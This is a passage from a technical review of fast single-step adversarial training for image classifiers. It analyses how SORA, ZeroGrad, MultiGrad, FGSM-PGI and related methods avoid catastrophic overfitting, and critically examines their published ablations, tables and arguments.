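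Teymourian and colleagues do not define "clamping step-size". Their appendix mentions clipping step sizes only in connection with the cap α_max, which full SORA already has. The row could refer to a lower cap, no cap, or clipping of the finished perturbation to the budget. Clipping to the budget seems the most likely, because it would weaken the attack, which would explain the higher clean accuracy. Changing the cap to 12/255 or 20/255 had a much smaller effect in their other tests. If this reading is right, the 11-point loss agrees with de Jorge and colleagues' finding that clipping harms N-FGSM.

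### Which component does the work on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the step limit stayed at its cap in all but a few early batches, so the adaptive step cannot have prevented a collapse there.

At the cap, SORA is almost the same as N-FGSM. A uniform draw between 0 and 16 is the same as 8 plus a uniform draw between −8 and 8. In units of 1/255, the network therefore trains on

x + η + 8 · sign(g) + ξ

where η and ξ are both uniform noise between −8 and 8. This is N-FGSM with k = ε and α = ε, plus a second portion of noise added after the gradient computation. The root-mean-square change per pixel value is about 10.3, compared with 12.2 for N-FGSM's default settings. The results are almost the same too. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests, SORA reached 79.9% clean and 48.6% PGD-10 accuracy, and N-FGSM reached 79.1% and 48.7%. The likeliest explanation for SORA's stability on CIFAR-10 is therefore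 the one that applies to N-FGSM, random noise without clipping.

Their tests of different settings show how the two datasets differ. The table gives PGD-10 accuracy, in percent, for three caps and two values of α₀.

| Cap | CIFAR-10, α₀ = 0.02 | CIFAR-10, α₀ = 0.05 | PathMNIST, α₀ = 0.02 | PathMNIST, α₀ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12/255 | 45.70 | 45.15 | 43.59 | 46.85 |
| 16/255 | 48.70 | 48.51 | 45.56 | 19.90 |
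| 20/255 | 49.36 | 49.58 | 44.50 | 25.57 |

On CIFAR-10, only the cap matters. Raising it makes the network more robust but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from 84.0% at the lowest cap to 75.9% at the highest. The cap is a fixed setting that someone has to choose, like the step size in N-FGSM.

On PathMNIST with α₀ = 0.02, the cap makes little difference because the rule often keeps the step below it. Raising α₀ to 0.05 lets the step reach 16/255 whenever v is above 0.2, and robust accuracy drops to 19.9%. This supports the ablation result that long steps cause the failure on this dataset and shortening them prevents it.

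However, the highest PathMNIST score in the table comes from a setting where the rule was probably inactive. With α₀ = 0.05 and a cap of 12/255, the limit stays at the cap unless v falls below about −0.06. A fixed limit of 12/255 might therefore have worked just as well on PathMNIST. These figures appear to come from single runs, and PathMNIST runs vary a lot. The 25.57% in the last row became 45.35% with faster averaging of v.

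The adaptive rule is useful because CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST need different step sizes. Capping the step at 12/255 lowers robust accuracy by three points on CIFAR-10, where 16/255 is safe. Halving N-FGSM's step raised PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. SORA took longer steps on CIFAR-10 than on PathMNIST with the same settings, which avoids the training runs needed to search for a step size.

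Teymourian and colleagues chose α₀ and the averaging rate using PathMNIST, so it is not an independent test of this advantage. Slower averaging (a weight of 0.02 on each new batch instead of 0.05) lowered robust accuracy from 45.6% to 35.8%. The step limit changed often on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so the rule is active on at least one dataset they did not use for tuning.

Larger budgets probably make the rule more active on CIFAR-10 as well. The cap grows with the budget but α₀ does not, so at a budget of 16/255 the step reaches its cap of 32/255 only when v is above 0.84. SORA did not collapse at that budget in any of three seeds, and reached 67.7% clean and 27.1% PGD-10 accuracy. N-FGSM's clean accuracy was 6.5 points lower and its PGD-10 accuracy 2.1 points higher. We would expect this difference if SORA had shortened its steps and so trained on a weaker attack.

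## ZeroGrad and MultiGrad, which drop unreliable gradient entries

SORA shortens the step for a whole batch when the loss is curved. ZeroGrad and MultiGrad keep the step size fixed but skip the gradient step at pixels where the gradient's sign is unreliable. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues proposed both methods in *ZeroGrad* (2021), and a journal version followed in 2023. ZeroGrad drops the smallest entries of the input gradient, and MultiGrad drops those whose sign differs between noisy copies of the image.

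### Why small entries matter

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny entry moves its pixel as far as a large one. Suppose a small weight change turns an entry from +0.0001 to −0.0001. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM then shifts that pixel by −8/255 instead of +8/255. The training image changes by 16/255 at that pixel, as much as if the entry had gone from +1 to −1.

Golgooni and colleagues argue that these flips become more common late in training because robust networks have more input gradient entries close to zero. That would explain why a collapse usually takes many epochs to appear.

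A flip matters only if the entry is larger at the attacked image than at the original, which requires the loss to curve within the budget. If the loss were linear there, an entry near zero at the original image would also be near zero at the attacked image, and moving the pixel would hardly change the loss. The small-entry explanation therefore adds to Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account of lost linearity.

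### The argument for sudden weight updates

Golgooni and colleagues also try to explain why the collapse is so sudden. Let L be the loss on an attacked image. The perturbation δ depends on the weights θ, so the full derivative of the loss has two terms:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ) · ∂L/∂δ

The first term treats the perturbation as fixed. The second accounts for how the perturbation changes with the weights, and for FGSM it contains the derivative of the sign function. That derivative is infinite at zero and zero everywhere else.

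At a minimum of the loss, the two terms must cancel when summed over the training images. Golgooni and colleagues consider a gradient entry that is exactly zero at the original image but not at the attacked image, and that changes with the weights. Such an entry makes the second term infinite, so the first term would have to be infinite too. Training uses the first term to update the weights, so they conclude that the network may receive a huge update as it approaches a minimum.

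This does not follow for ordinary training. The training program computes the perturbation and then treats it as fixed, so it never computes the second term and does not move towards a point where the two terms cancel. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that RS-FGSM's weight update leaves out the second term, and that this term is zero almost everywhere. The first term is finite, because it is the gradient of an ordinary network on a given image. If the second term is infinite, the two cannot cancel, and the point is not a smooth minimum.

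A weaker version of the argument holds. When the sign of a gradient entry flips, the loss on that training image jumps by roughly 2ε times the entry's size at the attacked image. If one weight update flips many signs, the next perturbations may be quite different from those the network has learned to resist, and the following update may be larger than usual. Experiments would have to measure how large it is, and Golgooni and colleagues do not explain why a large update would destroy robustness.

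Zhang and colleagues tested Fast-BAT, a method that avoids the sign function. It moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry and includes an approximation of the missing term in the weight update. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it reached 27.7% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 26.0% for GradAlign and 21.8% for RS-FGSM. This fits the view that the sign function is a weak point, but the added term could also explain the gain. Fast-BAT also takes 2.7 times as long as RS-FGSM. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they do not show which networks had collapsed by the end.

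### Measurements around a collapse

Golgooni and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using RS-FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 16/255, which is large enough to cause a collapse. They measured how much the weights in three convolution kernels changed in each epoch. All three kernels changed far more in the epoch of the collapse than in any other.

They also compared the perturbations for the same batch in consecutive epochs, and the difference jumped when training collapsed. When they set the smallest 35% of gradient entries to zero, neither happened.

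These changes happen together, but they were measured only once per epoch, so it is unclear which came first. The collapse itself could change the perturbations, since de Jorge and colleagues found that input gradients grew by several orders of magnitude after a collapse. The accuracy drop that Pan tracked took 75 batches, so a single enormous update cannot have caused it, though a series of large updates might have.

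Limiting the size of the weight updates is a better test. Golgooni and colleagues did this by capping the gradients used for the update in RS-FGSM training with the same long step. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in percent, over three seeds.

| Cap | Clean | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46.67 ± 0.28 | 35.11 ± 0.04 |
| 0.06 | 69.04 ± 0.56 | 45.48 ± 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 78.23 ± 2.08 | 31.11 ± 22.00 |

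The two lower caps prevented the collapse in every run. With the highest cap, the best run reached 48.5%, and the mean and standard deviation imply that one of the other two runs ended near zero. The results support the idea that large updates contribute to the collapse, but the lower caps also slowed training so much that the network classified far fewer unaltered images correctly. The lower caps may have prevented the collapse only because the network never reached the stage at which it happens.

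The best evidence that small gradient entries are unreliable comes from a comparison with PGD-10. Golgooni and colleagues took a network trained with plain FGSM and measured the percentage of all pixel values that each method moved in the opposite direction to PGD-10.

| Method | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17.58 | 48.53 |
| ZeroGrad, dropping 40% of entries | 6.49 | 28.66 |
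| MultiGrad, 3 noisy copies | 11.48 | 12.82 |

Before the collapse, dropping the smallest 40% of entries removed 11.1 of the 17.6 percentage points of disagreement. This means the small entries had the wrong sign about 28% of the time, compared with about 11% for the other 60%. After the collapse, the same calculation gives 50% for the small entries and 48% for the rest. The signs are then nearly random regardless of entry size, so dropping small entries can help only by preventing the collapse.

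MultiGrad's figure barely rises, which Golgooni and colleagues take as a sign that it resembles PGD, but chance is a simpler explanation. If every sign were set by an independent coin flip, all three copies would agree on only a quarter of the entries. Half of those, or 12.5% of all entries, would disagree with PGD-10, which is almost exactly the reported figure.

### ZeroGrad

For each image, ZeroGrad takes these steps:

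1. Add uniform noise within the budget and compute the input gradient at the noisy image.
2. Rank the entries by absolute value and set the lowest fraction q to zero.
3. Move every remaining pixel value by α = 2ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Leave the others where the noise put them.
4. Clip the total to the budget and update the weights on the resulting image.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the default q = 0.35 drops about 1,075 of them. (The published pseudocode omits the absolute value on one side of the comparison, and would therefore drop every negative entry. The text of the paper has it right.)

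The step of 16 is unusually long. It can move a pixel from −8 to +8, so every pixel that takes the step ends at the edge of the budget. For these pixels, the noise affects only where the program computes the gradient. The dropped pixels keep their noise, which is anywhere between −8 and 8.

Dropping the smallest entries weakens the attack less than dropping the same number of larger ones. If the loss is linear, dropping an entry reduces the attack's increase in the loss by ε times the entry's size. If the entries followed a bell curve, dropping the smallest 35% would reduce that increase by only about 10%. Dropping the smallest 70% would reduce it by about 42%, so a large q weakens the attack much more.

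### MultiGrad

Not every small entry is unreliable, so ZeroGrad gives up some useful parts of the attack. MultiGrad tests the signs directly:

1. Make N copies of the image, each with different uniform noise within the budget, and compute the input gradient at each one. The default is N = 3.
2. Keep an entry if its sign is the same in all N gradients, and otherwise set it to zero.
3. Starting from the original image, move every pixel value with a kept entry by ε in the direction of the sign.
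4. Update the weights on this image.

The finished perturbation contains no noise. Each pixel either moves by the full budget or keeps its original value.

MultiGrad can drop a different number of entries for each image, and that number can change during training. Golgooni and colleagues report that its average pixel change fell from 7.15/255 in epoch 2 to 6.13/255 in epoch 52. A full step at every pixel averages 7.89/255, slightly below 8 because some pixels are already near black or white. MultiGrad therefore dropped about 9% of entries at first and 22% by the end. This supports the claim that unreliable signs become more common during training, and it suggests that many of the 35% of entries ZeroGrad drops are safe to keep.

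With N = 1, every entry would pass the test, so MultiGrad would compute the gradient at a noisy image and apply the step to the original one. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that RS-FGSM training fails when the noise is used this way. MultiGrad reached 48.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two copies, so checking the signs seems to prevent this failure. Accuracy was similar with three copies (47.9%), four (48.3%) and five (47.9%).

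### Results at 8/255

Golgooni and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with two seeds per method, for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 15 on SVHN. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy against PGD-50-10, both in percent. The SVHN results come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Training times are in minutes, for CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Time |
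|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.32 / 45.10 | 56.94 / 23.78 | 92.25 / 38.73 | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 81.61 / 47.55 | 53.70 / 25.08 | 88.36 / 39.42 | 22.6 |
| MultiGrad | 81.38 / 47.85 | 53.32 / 25.31 | 90.25 / 43.66 | 43.9 |
| GradAlign | 81.00 / 47.58 | 51.92 / 24.52 | 92.36 / 42.08 | 87.9 |
| PGD-2 | 82.15 / 48.43 | 52.45 / 26.72 | 92.68 / 47.28 | 33.8 |
| PGD-10 | 81.88 / 50.04 | 51.29 / 26.79 | 91.92 / 52.08 | 124.2 |

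RS-FGSM needed a different step size for each dataset. On CIFAR-100, its recommended step of 1.25ε led to a collapse, and the result in the table is for a step of ε.

ZeroGrad was about as robust as GradAlign on the two CIFAR datasets and took a quarter of the time. It takes no longer than RS-FGSM because finding the threshold needs no extra pass through the network. On SVHN, its lead over RS-FGSM was smaller than its standard deviation of 1.9 points, and its clean accuracy was about four points lower.

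Under AutoAttack, ZeroGrad reached 43.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 21.2% on CIFAR-100, while MultiGrad reached 44.4% and 21.6%. On SVHN, ZeroGrad reached 30.1% and MultiGrad 38.2%. ZeroGrad's SVHN accuracy was more than nine points lower than under PGD, compared with a drop of only about four points on each CIFAR dataset. PGD probably overstated ZeroGrad's robustness on SVHN, so there may have been some gradient masking.

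MultiGrad is hard to justify on these figures. It computes three gradients for the attack, so training takes about twice as long as with RS-FGSM. PGD-2 was faster than MultiGrad and more robust on all three datasets. Golgooni and colleagues note that several graphics cards can compute MultiGrad's gradients at the same time, whereas PGD must take its steps in order. Using several cards shortens training but does not reduce the total computation.

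Gains were smaller in later tests at this budget. In de Jorge and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, ZeroGrad reached 47.1% accuracy and MultiGrad 47.3% under PGD-50-10, compared with 46.1% for RS-FGSM. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, ZeroGrad averaged 45.9% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points over three seeds. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 25.0% and varied much less between seeds.

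### Choosing q, and where the methods fail

ZeroGrad's main weakness is that the right q depends on the problem. Golgooni and colleagues used 0.35 for CIFAR-10, 0.45 for CIFAR-100 and 0.7 for SVHN. They also needed 0.45 for a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, and for a ResNet-18 trained for about 100 epochs instead of 52. Too small a value allows a collapse, and too large a value weakens the attack. On CIFAR-10, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered robust accuracy from 48.0% to 46.0% and raised clean accuracy from 81.3% to 82.3%.

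Their rule of thumb for choosing q is to estimate how much of a typical image is irrelevant to its label. They suggest that SVHN needs a high q because most of each photograph is background around the house number. The background cannot be the whole explanation, because a wider network or a longer training schedule requires a higher q for the same images. In practice, finding q takes trial and error, such as raising it after a collapse and resuming from an earlier checkpoint.

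MultiGrad needs less tuning at 8/255 and works better in long training. With three copies, it did not collapse in runs of up to 202 epochs, and its robust accuracy rose slightly, from 48.1% after 52 epochs to 49.0% after 202. The learning rate in these runs dropped only near the end, and training stopped two epochs after the drop, which avoided most robust overfitting.

Neither method does well at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. MultiGrad collapsed with its usual step of ε. ZeroGrad reached 19.3% robust accuracy, but needed a shorter step of 1.5ε and q = 0.6. RS-FGSM reached 16.7% with its step cut to 0.75ε, and the reported accuracy for GradAlign was 28.9%. Golgooni and colleagues reached about 28% by taking two ZeroGrad steps, which is slower than the single-step method. They also argue that 16/255 is a poor test because such a large perturbation can change what an image shows. De Jorge and colleagues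 also found that ZeroGrad avoided collapse but was less robust than N-FGSM and GradAlign at large budgets. They chose a new q for every budget and dataset.

### Whether the perturbations are just smaller

Leaving some pixels out of the gradient step makes the average perturbation smaller, and a shorter step alone can delay a collapse. To check whether this explained ZeroGrad's results, Golgooni and colleagues compared average pixel changes during a 52-epoch CIFAR-10 run. ZeroGrad's average was 6.5/255, between the 6.0/255 of RS-FGSM with a step of ε and the 6.8/255 of RS-FGSM with a step of 1.25ε. Both versions of RS-FGSM reached only about 45% robust accuracy, and they report that RS-FGSM did not come close to ZeroGrad or MultiGrad at any step size.

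Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation concerns the root-mean-square change, which gives more weight to large changes than the average does. ZeroGrad's root-mean-square change is ε√(1 − 2q/3), or about 7.0/255 with q = 0.35, compared with 6.5/255 and 7.1/255 for the two versions of RS-FGSM. So by this measure too, ZeroGrad's advantage does not come from smaller perturbations overall.

The control does not show that the *smallest* entries are the right ones to drop. Dropping a random 35% of entries would test that. Li, Liu and colleagues' masking experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because blanking out 40% of each image's pixels without regard to the gradient also prevented collapse at this budget.

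*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* describes a gentler way to reduce the influence of small entries. Its attack moves each pixel by an amount proportional to

sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

where gᵢ is the gradient entry. As p grows, the exponent approaches zero and the attack becomes FGSM. For any finite p, the movement shrinks smoothly to zero as the entry does, so a small entry that changes sign no longer makes its pixel jump. With p = 4, an entry a thousand times smaller than another moves its pixel a tenth as far. With p = 32 it still moves it 80% as far.

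In CIFAR-10 tests at 8/255, p values of 32 and above delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, while lower values prevented it but gave less robust networks. The small-entry explanation predicts this. But a lower p also shortens the whole perturbation, to at most 78% of FGSM's length for p = 32, so these tests do not separate the two effects as well as ZeroGrad's control does. The paper's full method chooses p for each image, using a lower value when a few entries dominate the gradient.

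### Small entries in images with large gradients

ZeroGrad drops small gradient entries as unreliable, while Huang and colleagues found that images with *large* gradient norms collapse first. The two are compatible because an image can have a large gradient norm even if most of its entries are near zero. For example, an image with 100 gradient entries of size 0.01 and nearly 3,000 close to zero has a norm of about 0.1. An image with 3,072 entries of size 0.001 has a smaller norm, about 0.055, but far fewer entries near zero.

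Gradients do become more like the first example when training collapses. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* estimates how many entries contribute meaningfully to a gradient by dividing the square of the sum of their absolute values by the sum of their squares. The result ranges from 1, when only one entry is nonzero, to 3,072, when all entries are equally large. This estimate fell sharply as a collapse began.

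A large gradient norm could also make sign flips more harmful. The jump in the loss after a flip depends on the size of that gradient entry at the attacked image, which is likely to be greater when the network is very sensitive to the image's pixels. ATAS reduces this risk by shortening the step at every pixel of such an image. ZeroGrad drops the same fraction of entries from every image, and multiplying an image's gradient by ten would not change its perturbation.

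## FGSM-PGI, which starts from earlier perturbations

FGSM-PGI changes where the gradient step begins, whereas ZeroGrad and MultiGrad change which pixels take the step. For each image, FGSM-PGI starts from a perturbation saved earlier in training instead of fresh noise, takes one FGSM step, and saves the result for later use. This can make the attack stronger without computing more gradients, but it may need a lot of memory.

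Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed FGSM-PGI in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* after tracking how often the training attack fooled the network. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate dropped sharply around epoch 20 with plain FGSM and around epoch 74 with RS-FGSM, just as each network lost its robustness. PGD-2 training, which can fail at larger budgets, did not collapse in 110 epochs. PGD-2 amounts to an FGSM step that starts from another FGSM perturbation, so the researchers looked for a similar starting point that needs no extra gradient.

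### Why an old perturbation still fools the network

A network's weights usually change little from one epoch to the next, so it keeps making similar mistakes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured this during PGD-10 training. They saved the network after each of three consecutive epochs, attacked each saved copy, and tried the resulting images on the network from the following epoch. The ratios of error counts and of losses between the two networks were above 0.93 for all three copies. Images made with networks trained from other random seeds transferred less well.

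The effect of the attack also builds up across epochs. Zheng and colleagues took one gradient step per epoch, starting each step from the previous epoch's perturbation. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of single steps raised the loss as much as 12 PGD steps against the final network. On handwritten digits, 40 epochs matched 35 PGD steps.

These measurements come from PGD training, in which the network changes gradually. During a collapse, the network can change completely within a fraction of an epoch. A perturbation saved before the collapse might then be especially useful, because it was computed when the gradient still pointed towards harmful perturbations. Zheng and colleagues did not test this because they aimed to save computation.

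### How ATTA carries perturbations between epochs

Their method, ATTA, which ATAS builds on, starts each attack from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch.

Random crops and flips complicate the reuse. On CIFAR-10, the program adds a border of four pixels to each 32 × 32 image, cuts out a random 32 × 32 window, and sometimes flips it. A perturbation saved for one window would be in the wrong place for the next. ATTA therefore stores a perturbation for the whole padded image and takes these steps in each epoch:

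1. Cut the same window out of the image and its stored perturbation, and flip both or neither.
2. Take the attack step from the stored perturbation, and clip the total to the budget.
3. Update the weights on the resulting image.
4. Undo the flip and write the new perturbation back into its place in the padded image.

With this matching and one attack step per epoch, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 51.0% accuracy under PGD-20. Reusing perturbations without matching them lowered this to 42.6% and raised clean accuracy from 85.7% to 91.7%, which suggests that the misplaced perturbations made a weak attack. Training without crops and flips gave 41.6% under PGD-20.

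Early in training, the weights change fast, so saved perturbations quickly go out of date. ATTA therefore replaces them all with small random noise every 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, but it never resets them on the digit images.

Zheng and colleagues report that ATTA with one step took 134 minutes, while PGD-10 took 2,027 minutes and reached only 47.1%. Reusing perturbations cannot explain all of this speedup, because ATTA with ten steps per epoch took 690 minutes, a third of PGD-10's time for the same number of attack steps. The training setups must also have differed. ATTA trained for only 40 epochs, which would also have limited robust overfitting.

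### Three starting points

Jia and colleagues tested three ways to reuse perturbations. Here, s(δ) is the sign of the input gradient at x + δ, and clip denotes clipping to the budget.

**FGSM-BP** starts from the perturbations of the previous batch:

δ_new = clip( δ_batch + α · s(δ_batch) )

The batches are random, so each image gets a perturbation made for an unrelated image.

**FGSM-EP** starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, as ATTA does:

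δ_new = clip( δ_epoch + α · s(δ_epoch) )

**FGSM-MEP** also keeps a running sum m of each image's gradient signs over all epochs. With η as the saved start, it computes:

m_new = μ · m + s(η)

δ = clip( η + α · s(η) )

η_new = clip( η + α · sign(m_new) )

The network trains on x + δ, and the next epoch starts from η_new. The decay factor μ is 0.3, so each epoch counts 0.3 times as much as the next. The pseudocode in Jia, Zhang and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for "Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training"* uses uniform random noise for the first epoch or, in FGSM-BP, for the first batch of each epoch.

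Suppose the perturbation budget and step size are both 8, in units of 1/255. In the first epoch, one pixel's perturbation starts at a random value of −3 and the gradient is positive, so the network trains with the perturbation at +5. FGSM-EP saves this value and starts from it in the second epoch. Another positive gradient then takes the perturbation to +13, which clipping cuts to +8. RS-FGSM with the same step and a new random start of −3 would reach only +5 again.

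FGSM-BP would start the second epoch's step from another image's perturbation. If that perturbation was −8 at this pixel, a positive step would bring it back to 0. An unrelated starting point can therefore cancel the gradient step, as random noise can.

FGSM-MEP also saves +5 after the first epoch, with m = 1. If the second sign is positive, m becomes 1.3, and the program trains with the pixel at 8 and saves that value. If the second sign is negative, m becomes 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and the program trains with the pixel at −3 and saves that value. FGSM-EP would train with and save the same values in both cases.

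This is true in general when μ = 0.3. Each sign is +1 or −1, so all earlier epochs together contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43, which is too little to outweigh the current sign. Under the published formulas, FGSM-MEP is therefore identical to FGSM-EP, except where a gradient entry is exactly zero. The momentum could change the start only if μ were above 0.5. Any difference in their results must come from chance or from code that does not follow the formulas.

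Jia and colleagues also give a proof that their starting point leads to faster convergence than a random one, but it does not apply to the method as they use it. The proof assumes that the final perturbation lies within a Euclidean distance of ε from the start. A step of 8/255 at each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values covers a distance of 443/255, about 55 times that limit.

### What the start and the penalty each contribute

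FGSM-PGI adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + η)‖²

Here η is the starting perturbation, δ is the final one, and f gives the network's outputs. The penalty pushes the network to give similar outputs at both ends of the attack step. Jia and colleagues set λ to 10 in the paper, although the supplement also gives a value of 8. The penalty also works with a random start, so they could test it separately from starting at earlier perturbations.

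The table shows accuracy, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 110 epochs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-50 and under AutoAttack.

| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (RS-FGSM) | 83.8 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 84.4 / 50.6 / 46.8 |
| Previous batch | 86.6 / 44.4 / 42.1 | 83.1 / 53.3 / 47.2 |
| Previous epoch | 86.3 / 45.0 / 42.8 | 81.3 / 53.6 / 46.8 |
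| Momentum | 86.6 / 45.7 / 43.3 | 81.7 / 54.2 / 49.0 |

Either change alone was enough to avoid a collapse. Starting from earlier perturbations without the penalty gave 42% to 43% accuracy under AutoAttack, while using the penalty with random noise gave 46.8%.

With the penalty in place, replacing the noise with earlier perturbations added 0.0 to 2.2 points under AutoAttack. The momentum version gained the most, though it should be the same as the previous-epoch version. All three starts gained about three points under PGD-50, but AutoAttack is the stronger test. Most of FGSM-PGI's robustness therefore comes from the penalty, which increases training time from 51 to 73 minutes.

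Without the penalty, starting from the previous batch's perturbations came within 0.7 points of starting from the previous epoch's under AutoAttack. This also makes the original explanation less convincing, because if the start helped by already being a good attack on the image, a perturbation made for an unrelated image should have done much worse.

The evidence that the starting point prevents a collapse also depends on RS-FGSM collapsing under the same conditions, and RS-FGSM does not always collapse on this schedule. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), it also trained for 110 epochs and finished with 47.7% accuracy under PGD-10. The step size could matter too, because a shorter step alone can delay a collapse. Jia and colleagues give RS-FGSM's step as 1.25ε, while their analysis of FGSM-PGI assumes a step no longer than ε. A test with equal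 steps and several seeds would be more convincing.

The complete method still performs well for its training time. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-MEP matched PGD training's final AutoAttack accuracy (49.0% against 48.9%) in 73 minutes instead of 265. On CIFAR-100, the two were almost equal, at 25.4% and 25.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-MEP finished at 15.5% and PGD at 12.8%, though both had been more robust earlier in training. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, PGD was ahead, at 51.7% against 50.1%.

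### FGSM-PGK

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* extends the method in two ways and calls the result FGSM-PGK. The first change gives more weight to gradients from successful attacks:

m_new = μ · m + Γ · s(η), where Γ = 1 − (accuracy on attacked images) / (accuracy on clean images)

With this weight, earlier epochs can outweigh the current sign only if Γ has fallen below about 43% of its earlier level. The attack's success rate drops sharply in a collapse, so the saved starting point could then keep moving in the direction that worked before.

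The second change is to the weight average, a running average of the network's weights that researchers often test in place of the final weights. If the network collapses, an ordinary average eventually fails too, because it gradually incorporates the collapsed network's weights. With RS-FGSM, the averaged network's accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 45.2% and ended at zero.

FGSM-PGK instead tracks the ratio of accuracy on the training attack to accuracy on clean images. A high ratio suggests that the attack is failing. When the ratio passes a threshold ν, the method multiplies the average's decay rate, normally 0.999, by the ratio divided by ν, so the average follows the current weights more slowly. As written, the formula soon gives a decay rate above 1, which would push the average away from the current weights. Capping the rate at 1 would freeze the average, which is presumably the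 intention.

With this change, the averaged RS-FGSM network finished with 46.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.5% on clean images. The average never feeds back into training, so it cannot stop the run from collapsing. It preserves a robust copy of the network, much as early stopping does, but without running PGD checks.

In the ablation, the penalty again contributed the most. At the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, the new starting point alone gave 44.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the weight average raised this to 46.1%, while adding the penalty instead raised it to 49.0%. All three together gave 49.5%.

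FGSM-PGK's gains over FGSM-PGI were larger on harder problems. On Tiny-ImageNet, final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 15.5% to 17.9%. With the WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it rose from 50.1% to 53.3% at the best checkpoint. This also exceeded PGD's 51.7%, but the PGD network did not use weight averaging. FGSM-PGK also avoided collapse at budgets up to 16/255, with the starting point, penalty and weight averaging all in use.

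### The memory cost

Storing a perturbation for every image takes more memory as datasets grow. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan and Yao measured peak graphics-card memory of 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.56 GB for RS-FGSM. The momentum version stores a perturbation and a running sum for each pixel value, which takes nearly 10 GB for 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels at four bytes per number. Temporary copies may account for much of the remaining difference.

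ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and storing one perturbation for each at the usual 224 × 224 pixels would take about 770 GB. Jia and colleagues therefore used only the previous-batch version on ImageNet, which stores a single batch of perturbations. At a budget of 8/255, it reached 14.3% accuracy under PGD-50, while RS-FGSM ended at 0%. Training took 64 hours, compared with 45 for RS-FGSM. The penalty added about the same proportion of training time on CIFAR-10, so it was probably active on ImageNet too and may explain the higher accuracy.

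### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many images. Pan, Li and Yao argue in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) that FGSM-PGI already uses a limited form of universal perturbation. Data augmentation crops and flips an image differently in each epoch, so the stored perturbation combines gradients from many versions of the image.

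To test this, they built perturbations for CIFAR-10 images with FGSM, PGD and FGSM-PGI's momentum rule, then applied them to the original images and to cropped and flipped copies. FGSM and PGD perturbations worked well on the originals but much less well on the copies. The FGSM-PGI perturbations worked about equally well on both, even for test images.

If a start does not need to fit one exact image, many images can share it. Pan and colleagues tried three ways of sharing:

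- One perturbation serves the whole dataset.
- Each class has its own perturbation.
- Images with similar features share a perturbation. A small extra network, trained to predict the label from the main network's features, chooses one of 50 perturbations on CIFAR-10, 200 on CIFAR-100 or 300 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The program updates each shared perturbation with the momentum rule whenever an image uses it. Pan and colleagues also keep FGSM-PGI's penalty and add a weight average. In their pseudocode for the feature-based version, the shared perturbation determines only where the program computes the gradient, and the attack step starts from the original image. RS-FGSM training fails when its noise is used this way, so the penalty may be important for keeping this version stable.

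Using one shared perturbation cut memory use on Tiny-ImageNet to 4.58 GB, almost the same as for RS-FGSM. AutoAttack accuracy stayed within one percentage point of FGSM-PGI's on all three datasets in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Storing a perturbation for each image therefore seems to help little once the penalty is used.

### Batch momentum

Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, proposed TDAT, the single-step method that DDG builds on. It changes the start, the training labels and the loss. Gui and colleagues' journal extension gives the rule for the start, which averages perturbations over successive batches:

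δ = clip( δ_prev + ε · s(δ_prev) )

δ_next = 0.75 · δ_prev + 0.25 · δ

The network trains on x + δ, and the next batch starts from δ_next. Like FGSM-BP, this method stores only one batch of perturbations, but the average changes more slowly than FGSM-BP's starting point. Gradient signs from unrelated images often cancel, which keeps the starting perturbation small. If the signs were independent, the starting perturbation's root-mean-square size would be about 3.5/255 per pixel value, compared with 4.6/255 for uniform noise within the budget.

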